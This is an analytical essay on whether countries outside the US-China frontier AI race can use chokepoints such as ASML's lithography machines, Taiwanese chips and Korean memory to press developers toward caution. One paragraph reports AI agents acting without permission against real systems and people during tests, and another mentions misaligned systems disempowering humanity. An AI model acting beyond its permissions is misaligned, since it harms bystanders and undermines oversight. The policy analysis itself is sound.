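# Leverage of countries outside the frontier AI race over developers' risk-taking

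## Who bears the risk, who decides, and what counts as leverage

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them. These companies decide how fast to build the next model and how long to test it before release, though their governments occasionally intervene. People in other countries would share in the damage if a model went badly wrong. AI governance researchers increasingly study whether countries outside this race have something that developers or their governments want, and whether they could use it to obtain more caution.

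### The mismatch between risk and control

According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, and their companies have produced virtually all of the top-ranked models. The computing figure comes from 2025 data on large clusters, so the share may have changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable models, a broader class than frontier models, and credits the United States with 50 in 2025 and China with 30. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American developers, no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. Governments outside the race therefore have trouble even estimating the risk they bear.

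The Astralis Foundation, a funder that wants other countries to do more about AI risk, describes the main worries in its call for research proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. People could use advanced systems to make biological or cyber weapons that are extremely hard to defend against. Whoever controls the systems, even a small group, could gain power that nobody else can check. Systems with aims their makers never intended could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone. The foundation thinks the first systems this capable will almost certainly come from the United States or China. A pathogen would spread beyond the country where it was made, and software with an internet connection would be even more likely to do so.

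Small failures to control AI have already affected outsiders. In July 2026, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues' *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). These accidents were far from catastrophic, but the people affected had no part in deciding to build or test the models.

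*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for five kinds of risk, even under pragmatic mitigations. One of the five was weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody can measure how likely a catastrophe is, so these figures are opinions and warrant the same caution as any poll about unprecedented events. The survey is perhaps more useful on the reasons for risk-taking. Its experts gave competitive pressure and failures of governance a 14 to 17 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. Under competitive pressure, a developer that takes precautions loses ground to one that does not.

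Developers and their home states have reason for caution, since a catastrophe would hit them too. But they collect most of the gain from moving fast and would suffer only part of the loss. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision a negative externality. Within one country, a government can correct it with a tax, a licence or a liability rule. No government has that authority over both the developers and the foreigners they endanger.

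Outsiders also depend on the same developers for protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, describes how a state can lose the frontier models it uses to defend its networks while attackers keep models that are nearly as good. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, find that foreign governments fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while still suffering its harms. A government with leverage may therefore use it all to get access to the models and have none left to ask for safer ones.

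### Which states count as non-developers

In their mapping of jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues count one as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. They took this threshold from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. The test separates states that can regulate at the point where a model acquires its capabilities from states that cannot. States that cannot have to deal with models made by foreign companies they "cannot license or tax". Outside the European Union, none of the mapped jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

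The mapping covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle powers" for all 20. They define the group by its position in the AI economy rather than by wealth, so it includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as Germany.

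A non-developer state is any state, rich or poor, that hosts no developer of frontier models. This covers most of the world. A middle power is a non-developer state or bloc with a large market, key industries, capital or diplomatic weight. A poor country with none of these can suffer as much from a catastrophe as a middle power such as Japan, but it has far less to withhold.

France and Canada sit near the boundary. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the line on estimated computing power. Mistral has since released a much larger model. Franzen (2026) reported in October, in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, that the company trained it on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. A rough calculation suggests that France still falls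 on the non-developer side. Each chip would have had to sustain about 4.8 quadrillion operations per second to reach a total of 10²⁶ operations in sixty days. That is close to the chip's theoretical maximum at the 8-bit precision common in training, and real training runs fall well short of that, so the total was more likely a few times 10²⁵. France is therefore within reach of the line, although a fixed count of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do.

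Britain is hard to classify. Google DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014 (Fortune, 2025). A test based on headquarters, read literally, might make Britain a developer state. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless list it among the twenty, and ownership supports that choice. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed an agreement with the company in December 2025, the other party was Google LLC of Mountain View, California. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives the AI Security Institute priority technical access to the company's frontier models. The agreement runs for 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. Having a frontier laboratory on its soil gives Britain more potential leverage than most countries on the list, but the parent company is subject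 to American law.

A government could try to join the frontier race by building its own model. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning publicly funded efforts to build national computing capacity, models or datasets. More than three-fifths of the national computing and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the computing projects. A state that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies thus still needs American chips, and Washington can exploit that need in a dispute.

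### Leverage, chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does by threatening to harm its interests or withhold something it wants. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's study on the blog Features and Targets, uses a similar working definition, the ability to alter or constrain the decisions of leading powers. Leverage can work without anyone cutting off supply. If officials in Washington change their plans because they expect a supplier to cut them off, the supplier's government has influenced them even though every shipment arrived on time.

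This makes leverage easy to overclaim. A country may have a company that the whole industry needs, and its ministers may say so often, without changing what the stronger state does. Evidence of leverage would be a decision that the stronger state would otherwise have made differently. Governments do use the term. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said in April 2026 that AI sovereignty would bring "greater leverage over the issues that matter most", as The National (2026) reported.

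Much of the discussion concerns chokepoints. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) explains that the word traditionally meant a narrow passage such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Suez Canal. In a supply chain, a chokepoint is an input that comes from few suppliers and is hard to replace or engineer around. Dylan adds that demand for it hardly falls when its price rises. An ordinary commodity with many sellers is not a chokepoint, however much of it an industry uses.

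The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman supplied the theory behind this way of thinking in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks of trade and communication grow lopsided, whereas many liberal scholars had expected them to disperse power by making everyone depend on everyone else. Newcomers join the networks that others already use, as when a bank chooses the messaging service that other banks use. They also link to firms at the centre of a network because those firms learn more than firms at the edge. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and they become hard to leave because everyone else would have to leave too.

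Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to coerce others. It can read the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They group both under the term weaponized interdependence, which they distinguish from market power, where a state with a large economy sets terms for entry to its market, and from simple bilateral dependence, where one country is another's only supplier of a good.

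A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operator. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the institutions to extract information and cut others off, provided they agreed with one another. In internet communications, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they exclude a whole country.

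This theory is only partly encouraging for non-developer states. It explains how a small country with one indispensable firm could have power out of proportion to its size. But Farrell and Newman find the central hubs mostly in the advanced industrial economies, especially the United States, so most states will be targets of this kind of coercion. A government that has a hub must still get a private company to cooperate. In *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay on European chokepoints, guywj sees no established way to do this in Western market economies.

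Dylan's study, which rests on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about export controls on chipmaking machines, ends with three conditions that a middle power must meet to have leverage:

1. It controls a chokepoint asset that leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, at least for as long as the dispute requires.

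How easily an asset can be replaced changes over time, and using it as leverage speeds the change. A buyer that has lost its supply, or fears losing it, funds alternatives it otherwise would not. The essay by guywj compares a chokepoint to a bee sting, which works once and badly harms the bee. A state's leverage may therefore be strong for a few years and weak afterwards.

A small state that blocks exports takes revenue from its own firm, which may be among the country's largest employers. The buyer loses one supplier among thousands, and that loss has to be very large to outweigh the harm to the small state.

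A state can escalate vertically, by applying more pressure in the same field, such as denying the supplier the foreign parts it needs for its own product, or horizontally, by applying pressure in another field, such as finance, trade or military protection. A state has escalation dominance if it can answer any pressure with greater pressure, so that the other side gives in first. According to Dylan, the United States has escalation dominance over much of the chip industry because almost every stage of production uses American designs, software and components.

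### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and can't be used to estimate the size of real risks. A developer state chooses between caution and speed. Speed brings it more income and prestige but also a higher chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cause losses of 200 for the developer state and 600 for all other states combined.

| | Caution | Speed |
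|---|---|---|
| Developer state's gain | 10 | 16 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 3% |
| Developer state's expected loss | 2 | 6 |
| **Value to developer state** | **8** | **10** |
| Outsiders' gain | 2 | 3 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | 6 | 18 |
| **Value to outsiders** | **−4** | **−15** |

The expected loss is the chance of catastrophe times the damage, so with speed the developer state expects to lose 3 percent of 200, or 6. It still prefers speed by 2. It has calculated its own risk correctly but left out the 600 that outsiders would lose. Outsiders are better off with caution by 11. For the world as a whole, caution is worth 4 and speed −5, so outsiders could in principle pay the developer state to slow down and both would gain.

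Now suppose the outsiders threaten a penalty of 5 if the developer state chooses speed. If the state believes the threat with probability *q*, speed is worth 10 − 5*q* to it. Caution is still worth 8, so the threat changes the choice only if 5*q* is greater than 2, or *q* is above 40 percent. In general, *q* must exceed the advantage of speed divided by the size of the penalty. A penalty of 20 would work at any probability above 10 percent, but a penalty smaller than 2 would fail even if it were certain.

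The developer state's own estimate of the danger matters just as much. If it put the chance of catastrophe from speed at 4 percent, speed would be worth 8, the same as caution, and at any higher estimate it would slow down without being threatened. If it put the chance at only 1.5 percent, speed would be worth 13, and a penalty of 5 could at best make speed equal to caution. Convincing evidence about risk can therefore have the same effect as a sanction, and a sanction can fail if the developer state is complacent about the risk.

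Retaliation weakens the outsiders' threat because they lose more by carrying it out. Suppose the developer state has chosen speed despite the threat, and the outsiders must decide whether to impose the penalty. They lose 1 in sales if they impose it, and gain 11 if the developer state then gives way. Without retaliation, they should impose it if they think the chance of success is above about 9 percent (1 divided by 11). If they would lose another 6 to retaliation, their total loss rises to 7 and they need a chance of about 64 percent. If they would lose more than 10 to retaliation, they should back down even if success is certain.

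The developer state can make the same calculation. Suppose it first estimates a 60 percent chance that the outsiders will act. Speed is then worth 7 to it, and it chooses caution. It then announces that it will retaliate if they act, sees that they now have less reason to do so, and lowers its estimate to 30 percent. Speed is worth 8.5 again, so it chooses speed. The outsiders have lost their leverage even though no one has imposed a penalty or retaliated.

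Retaliation is also a threat, though, and carrying it out hurts the state that made it. If the developer state expected to lose 1 by retaliating, its total loss from provoking the outsiders would be 6, and a belief of just over 33 percent would be enough to deter that state. In these terms, escalation dominance means that when the stronger state retaliates, it loses little and the weaker state loses a great deal.

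The example also suggests that Dylan's comparison of costs may be too strict for this subject. Outsiders who truly believe in the danger could sensibly spend 8 to inflict a penalty of 5 if they saw a better than 73 percent chance of success, because the expected loss they want to avoid is much larger than anything at stake in an ordinary trade dispute.

The outsiders are separate states, but that reasoning treats them as one actor. If their stake is divided equally among ten states, caution is worth 1.1 to each. If only one of them owns the supply that the developer state needs, that one loses the full 1 in sales and takes all of the retaliation. Any retaliation above 0.1 leaves it worse off than doing nothing, while the other nine would benefit from the caution without losing anything. Unless they share its losses, its threat is barely credible.

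The levers open to non-developer states differ in which of these numbers they would change. These states can restrict supplies of machines, minerals and chips, set conditions on entry to their markets, or invest capital and host data centres on terms they choose. They can also vote and speak together in international bodies, refuse to sign declarations, form a treaty coalition, or bargain over payment for the risk they bear.

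## Dutch lithography machines and the export-control talks of 2022 to 2024

The Dutch company ASML is the only one that can make the machines that print the most advanced chips. People who think a middle power can have leverage over the AI race often cite it. Chatham House, a London think tank, advises some middle powers to specialise until others need them, and describes ASML's dominance as a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has suggested that other countries follow an "ASML strategy". From 2022 to 2024 the Dutch and American governments negotiated over which ASML machines could go to China, and those talks show how much leverage ASML gave the Netherlands.

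### How the machines work and why only ASML makes them

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a material that hardens or softens where light strikes it. The machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects it off one, onto the coating. The chipmaker washes away the soft parts, etches the uncovered surface with a corrosive chemical, strips off the remaining coating and starts again on the next layer.

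Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and chipmakers can use them for manufacturing generations, or nodes, from 40 nanometres down to 7. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, for nodes of 5 nanometres and below. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, and it dominates the market for immersion DUV machines, where it competes with Nikon.

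EUV light is hard to produce and steer. In the light source, a laser strikes each droplet of tin twice, 50,000 times a second, heating the droplets to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. Only the German company Zeiss can make these mirrors. Dylan cites estimates that developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars.

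ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and ASM International, and Dutch government subsidies covered about half of its research budget in its early years. It got into EUV through an American project. After Congress cut federal funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started their own consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, while ASML received a licence to manufacture EUV machines. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which made it the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

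Canon has tried to avoid EUV with nanoimprint, which stamps the circuit onto the wafer instead of projecting it. The stamps wear out too quickly, and analysts do not expect the method to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips.

### The talks, step by step

Export controls had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the US and Dutch governments were arguing about immersion DUV machines, which Chinese chipmakers could still buy.

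In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment to China and then asked its allies to adopt equivalent controls. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said the next month that the United States could not simply impose such controls, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, concluded a deal with the Dutch to limit exports of immersion machines, which neither government published.

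The Dutch controls followed in June 2023. They required a licence for machines with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. This figure measures how precisely a machine lines up a new layer of circuitry with the one below, and lower is better. The threshold covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models. But in September the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping these models until January 2024.

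In October 2023 the United States extended its export rules to less advanced ASML machines, with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to factories that make advanced chips. American export rules normally apply to a foreign product only if American content exceeds a certain share of its value, known as the de minimis threshold. The United States set the threshold at zero for these machines, so a single American part was enough to bring a Dutch machine under American law.

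In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the same machines, and the American rule then stopped applying to them. Dutch officials regained the power to decide on licences by adopting the American threshold.

By April 2024 the Biden administration was also urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing chipmaking equipment already in China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

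The United States took the last step in December 2024, when it issued a new version of its foreign direct product rule. The rule lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. The new version covered ASML machines re-exported from a third country.

### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching these talks and interviewing senior former Dutch and American officials. Dylan sorted their answers to three questions: whether the Netherlands would have acted when it did without American pressure, where any Dutch leverage came from, and why Washington did not use the foreign direct product rule sooner. ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope to have, so if it gave the Netherlands little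 leverage, a weaker one would probably give another country even less.

The interviews supported the view that the Dutch acted because of American pressure. The controls threatened real losses for the Netherlands. In 2024, 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales came from China, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch got something in return. The United States restricted its own companies first, and Lam Research, an American equipment maker, suffered most. The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese chipmakers manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, said at the time that allies kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the controls a down payment. One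 former official described them to Dylan as a bet that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly.

The Dutch also gained time, and ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, according to reports that Dylan cites. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Even the zero threshold may have suited the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced it to act. Officials on both sides recognised ASML's importance, but they also credited a small, capable team of Dutch experts, the government's close cooperation with the company, and Rutte's personal attention.

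Much of this looks weaker on closer inspection. Washington would not have introduced the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, so they were hardly a concession to the Dutch. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the January 2023 deal in advance, so the delay before the Dutch controls was planned. But American officials objected to the extra shipments when they learned of them, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, raised them with Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, in November 2023. Wennink blamed the Dutch government, which had been surprised by the scale of the sales. By January 2024 the government had revoked the licences for two of the models.

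The Biden administration waited to use the foreign direct product rule mainly because it wanted allies to cooperate willingly. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, though some had worried that allies would design American components out of their products. Several now thought they should have pushed harder or sooner, and one called the rule a "pistol on the table".

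The former officials' silence about retaliation is fairly good evidence that they did not seriously fear the Dutch would hold back EUV machines. They may not like to admit that a small ally worried them, but they did admit to worrying about allies replacing American parts, so at least one of them would probably have mentioned a serious fear of retaliation. However, there is no sign that the Dutch ever threatened to hold back the machines, so the interviews can't show how Washington would have responded to such a threat.

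The Dutch had some influence, mostly because Biden's officials wanted to stay on good terms with an ally. Those officials might have shown much the same patience to allies without a company like ASML. This influence also depends on who governs in Washington.

The study is also limited to one negotiation, and Dylan published it as a preview of a longer paper without giving the number of interviews. The dispute was about sales to China, and AI safety played no part in it. The Netherlands was resisting an American demand. If it asked for safety measures, it would have to get Washington to do something new, which is usually harder than delaying something Washington wants.

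### Why the United States could go further than the Netherlands

ASML depends on American suppliers and permission. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San Jose develops the tools that find defects on EUV-printed wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is the former Silicon Valley Group campus in Connecticut. The machines also rely on chips that American companies designed with American software.

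The United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by cutting off what ASML needs to build any machine for any customer. Dylan describes the likely result as mutually assured destruction at best. Washington could also use finance or military protection as leverage, and the Netherlands has no comparable way to retaliate in those areas. One interviewee could not see the Dutch winning a cycle of retaliation, and another thought it would take a tolerance for risk the Dutch had never shown.

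The American advantage inside the chip industry may be less complete than this suggests. If the Dutch stopped EUV deliveries and Washington responded by stopping Cymer's light sources, the response would punish ASML, but chipmakers would still have no new machines. American escalation dominance depends largely on pressure in other fields, and on the fact that ASML is a far larger part of the Dutch economy than any one supplier is of the American one.

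### The Nexperia dispute: pressure from China

The Netherlands had a similar experience with China in 2025, over much simpler chips. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes basic components for cars and consumer electronics. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies, since December 2024. At the end of September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which included Nexperia. The Dutch government intervened the same day (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia*, 2025).

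On 30 September the economic affairs minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the Netherlands had not used since 1952. Saha's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* (2025) reported that for a year Nexperia could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without the government's approval. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to the chief executive's alleged transfer of assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The government feared that Europe could lose access to the company's products in an emergency. The United States had warned that Nexperia would probably face sanctions unless it replaced the chief executive, according to Al Jazeera's *The Netherlands suspends takeover of Nexperia, easing tensions with China* (2025). Dutch officials denied acting under American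 pressure.

Members of Nexperia's own board brought a separate case, and in October a Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Honda and Nissan had to cut production, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other supplies. The chips were cheap and old in design, but carmakers could not replace them within a few weeks. China lifted the block in November after a trade deal with the United States that included a commitment to let Nexperia's Chinese sites resume deliveries. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, fifty days after issuing it, calling this a constructive step. The Dutch government had also been negotiating with Beijing, but in its statement it attributed the announcement that supplies would resume to the American-Chinese deal.

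The fight over the company continued after the suspension. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal kept its measures in place and described a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company that had severely disrupted production. Nexperia's Dutch entity stopped sending wafers to its Chinese operations. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 percent in the first half of 2026 and it lost 406 million yuan, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia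 officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia plan to gauge whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake.

The Dutch government was trying to protect a supply and wasn't asking China to change a policy, so the case is of little use for judging whether a Dutch threat could work. It is more useful for judging how well Dutch measures hold up under pressure. The minister gave up the order within two months, while European carmakers were short of chips. The court's measures have lasted more than a year and have cost Wingtech a great deal. Judges do not have to answer to carmakers or negotiate with Beijing, which may help explain the difference.

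### Where the controls stand in December 2026

The Netherlands still bans exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for more advanced immersion machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. ASML can sell other immersion machines there and can service many that Chinese chipmakers already own. American rules also apply. Relations were already strained in June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

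The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would tighten the rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version the same month. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold there.

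The potential losses are large, but ASML could survive them. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the company expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, and that demand from AI brought it record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected the bill to end Chinese demand for the less advanced tools.

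The Dutch government first tried to show that it was a reliable partner by joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, in June. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington at the time, lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Supporters of the bill carried on, and in November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Chinese state press (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

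Congress is due to vote later in December, with the bill probably attached to the annual defence act. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reported on 7 December that Sjoerdsma had cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington again. Countermeasures are now at least under discussion, unlike in the talks under Biden. If Congress drops or softens the bill because members fear countermeasures, that would be better evidence of Dutch leverage than anything in the interviews, though a defeat for other reasons would prove little.

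### Could the Netherlands withhold machines to obtain safety measures?

Suppose a Dutch government refused to license EUV machines for US-aligned chipmakers until Washington required, say, independent testing of frontier models before release. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, would be among the first to suffer.

The threat clearly meets the first of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, since nobody else sells EUV machines. The second condition, that the leading power must lose more than the middle power, is harder to judge. A long halt could cost American AI companies far more money than it would cost the Netherlands. But the Dutch would lose income at once, and they would lose much more than under the MATCH Act, because about 80 percent of ASML's sales are outside China. The halt would first hurt chipmakers in other countries, and American losses would build up slowly.

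The effects of a halt in ASML's deliveries would build up slowly because the machines already in factories would keep running. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If, for illustration, chipmakers had 300 in use and retired none, then after a year without deliveries they would have 300 instead of 370, or 19 percent fewer than planned. After two years they would have 32 percent fewer. If they started with 500, the shortfall after one year would be only 12 percent. Even these figures probably overstate the early effect on AI, because new machines take months to install and chipmakers could use their existing machines to make AI processors before phone chips.

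Withdrawing ASML's engineers would work faster. They work at customers' factories, and some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the EUV light source, take skills learned only through experience. A factory might manage for a while with its own staff and spare parts, but its output would presumably start to fall well before a halt in deliveries made much difference. American officials' interest in stopping maintenance in China suggests that they expect the same. Withdrawing the engineers would also be much more hostile than refusing a licence, and it would give customers a strong reason to train their own.

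A credible Dutch threat could shorten these delays, because a company planning a chip factory needs to know that the machines will arrive, and investors might react within days. But American officials did not consider such a threat credible from 2022 to 2024, and they would have the same reasons to doubt it now.

The plan would most likely fail on the third condition, withstanding escalation. The Dutch would have to endure American retaliation for a year or more before a halt in deliveries did serious damage. A government that saw AI as a mortal danger might accept that, and even welcome a breakdown in EUV production because it would slow the growth of computing power, but there is no sign that any Dutch government sees AI this way. A group of countries could share the losses better, especially if it included Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors, but the light source would still come from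 California.

The threat is even harder to use because Chinese chipmakers have no legal access to EUV machines, so a Dutch embargo would slow only the American side. Washington would see the embargo as help for China and would have a strong reason to refuse the demand, even if it accepted the case for testing.

The Netherlands might do better by offering the United States tighter limits on DUV sales and maintenance in China in exchange for safety commitments. Washington has been asking for these limits for four years. So far the Dutch have used their cooperation to protect ASML's sales and their own control over export policy. If the MATCH Act passes, the offer will lose most of its value, because the Commerce Department will have to impose the limits whether the Dutch agree or not.

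## Minerals, memory chips and chip factories

A halt in ASML's deliveries would slow AI only gradually, but other non-developer states supply goods that AI companies install or use up every week. Taiwan makes the processors, South Korea makes most of the memory that sits beside them, Japan makes chemicals and tools used to produce both, and several poorer countries mine the metals. The strength of such a position depends partly on market share, to which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, the time a new supplier needs to pass the buyer's tests, the stocks that buyers hold, and the time it takes to build new capacity.

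### Taiwanese chip factories

TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Semafor. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but their manufacturing processes differ from TSMC's, so a designer such as Nvidia would have to rework a chip before either could make it. TSMC's own plants abroad are the nearest substitute. Its first Arizona plant reached high-volume production in late 2024, and the company plans six there in total, according to Michigan Public (2025). Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist, expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

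A cut-off of Taiwanese chips would work much faster than a Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines. Suppose AI companies planned to double their computing power in a year by adding the same amount each month, and a Taiwanese halt cut those additions by 90 percent. The companies would have 18 percent less computing power than planned after three months and 45 percent less after a year. Chips already in warehouses would delay the effect by some weeks. Developers could also move processors from serving customers to training new models, so research would slow later than these figures suggest.

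Taiwan's leaders value the chip industry mainly as protection. They hope that China will hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needs, and that the United States will defend it for the same reason. This idea is called the silicon shield. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites estimates that a major disruption of Taiwanese production could raise American prices for logic chips by more than 50 percent. In a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government agreed to provide them $250 billion in credit. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that such investment could reinforce the shield by tying American interests more closely to Taiwan's. It could also weaken the shield, since each plant that opens in Arizona gives the United States a domestic supply of chips.

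If Taiwan's government wanted to slow AI development, it would have to threaten the United States, which it relies on for its defence. That puts it in a harder position than the Dutch government, although withholding Taiwan's chips would affect AI developers sooner than withholding Dutch chipmaking machines.

### South Korean memory and the shortage of 2026

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to it that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Samsung and SK Hynix dominate production, according to AMRO, an economic research body for East and Southeast Asia. ForcedAlpha's *The Memory Chokepoint* (2026) puts their joint share at about 79 percent and finds no production in the United States. ForcedAlpha sells data to investors, so the figure is best treated as approximate. The main alternative, the American company Micron, has little spare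 capacity. Under the same assumptions as in the Taiwanese example, a Korean halt would, after a year, leave AI companies with about 40 percent less computing power than planned.

Manufacturers make HBM on the same production lines as ordinary memory, or DRAM, which goes into servers, computers and phones. HBM earns more, so they moved capacity to it, causing the 2026 shortage of ordinary DRAM. In January S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts that Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM would rise 116 percent during the year.

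A supplier's threat is especially strong during a shortage like this one, because buyers have small stocks and no one else to buy from. Morningstar's *Raising Fair Value Estimates for Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix* describes the memory makers' bargaining power as unusually strong. But that power belonged to the two companies, which used it to get higher prices and longer contracts. On 24 July the South Korean government announced chip deals worth $950 billion between Korean and foreign companies, including five-year memory supply partnerships between SK Group and Nvidia, among others (TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026)).

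There is no sign that the South Korean government asked for any say over how developers test or release their models. The contracts will make it harder to ask later, since withholding memory would mean forcing South Korean companies to break them. The boom has also given South Korea more to lose from a confrontation. Fierce Network's *How South Korea became the memory backbone* points out that Samsung and SK Hynix now account for a significant share of the country's stock market indices.

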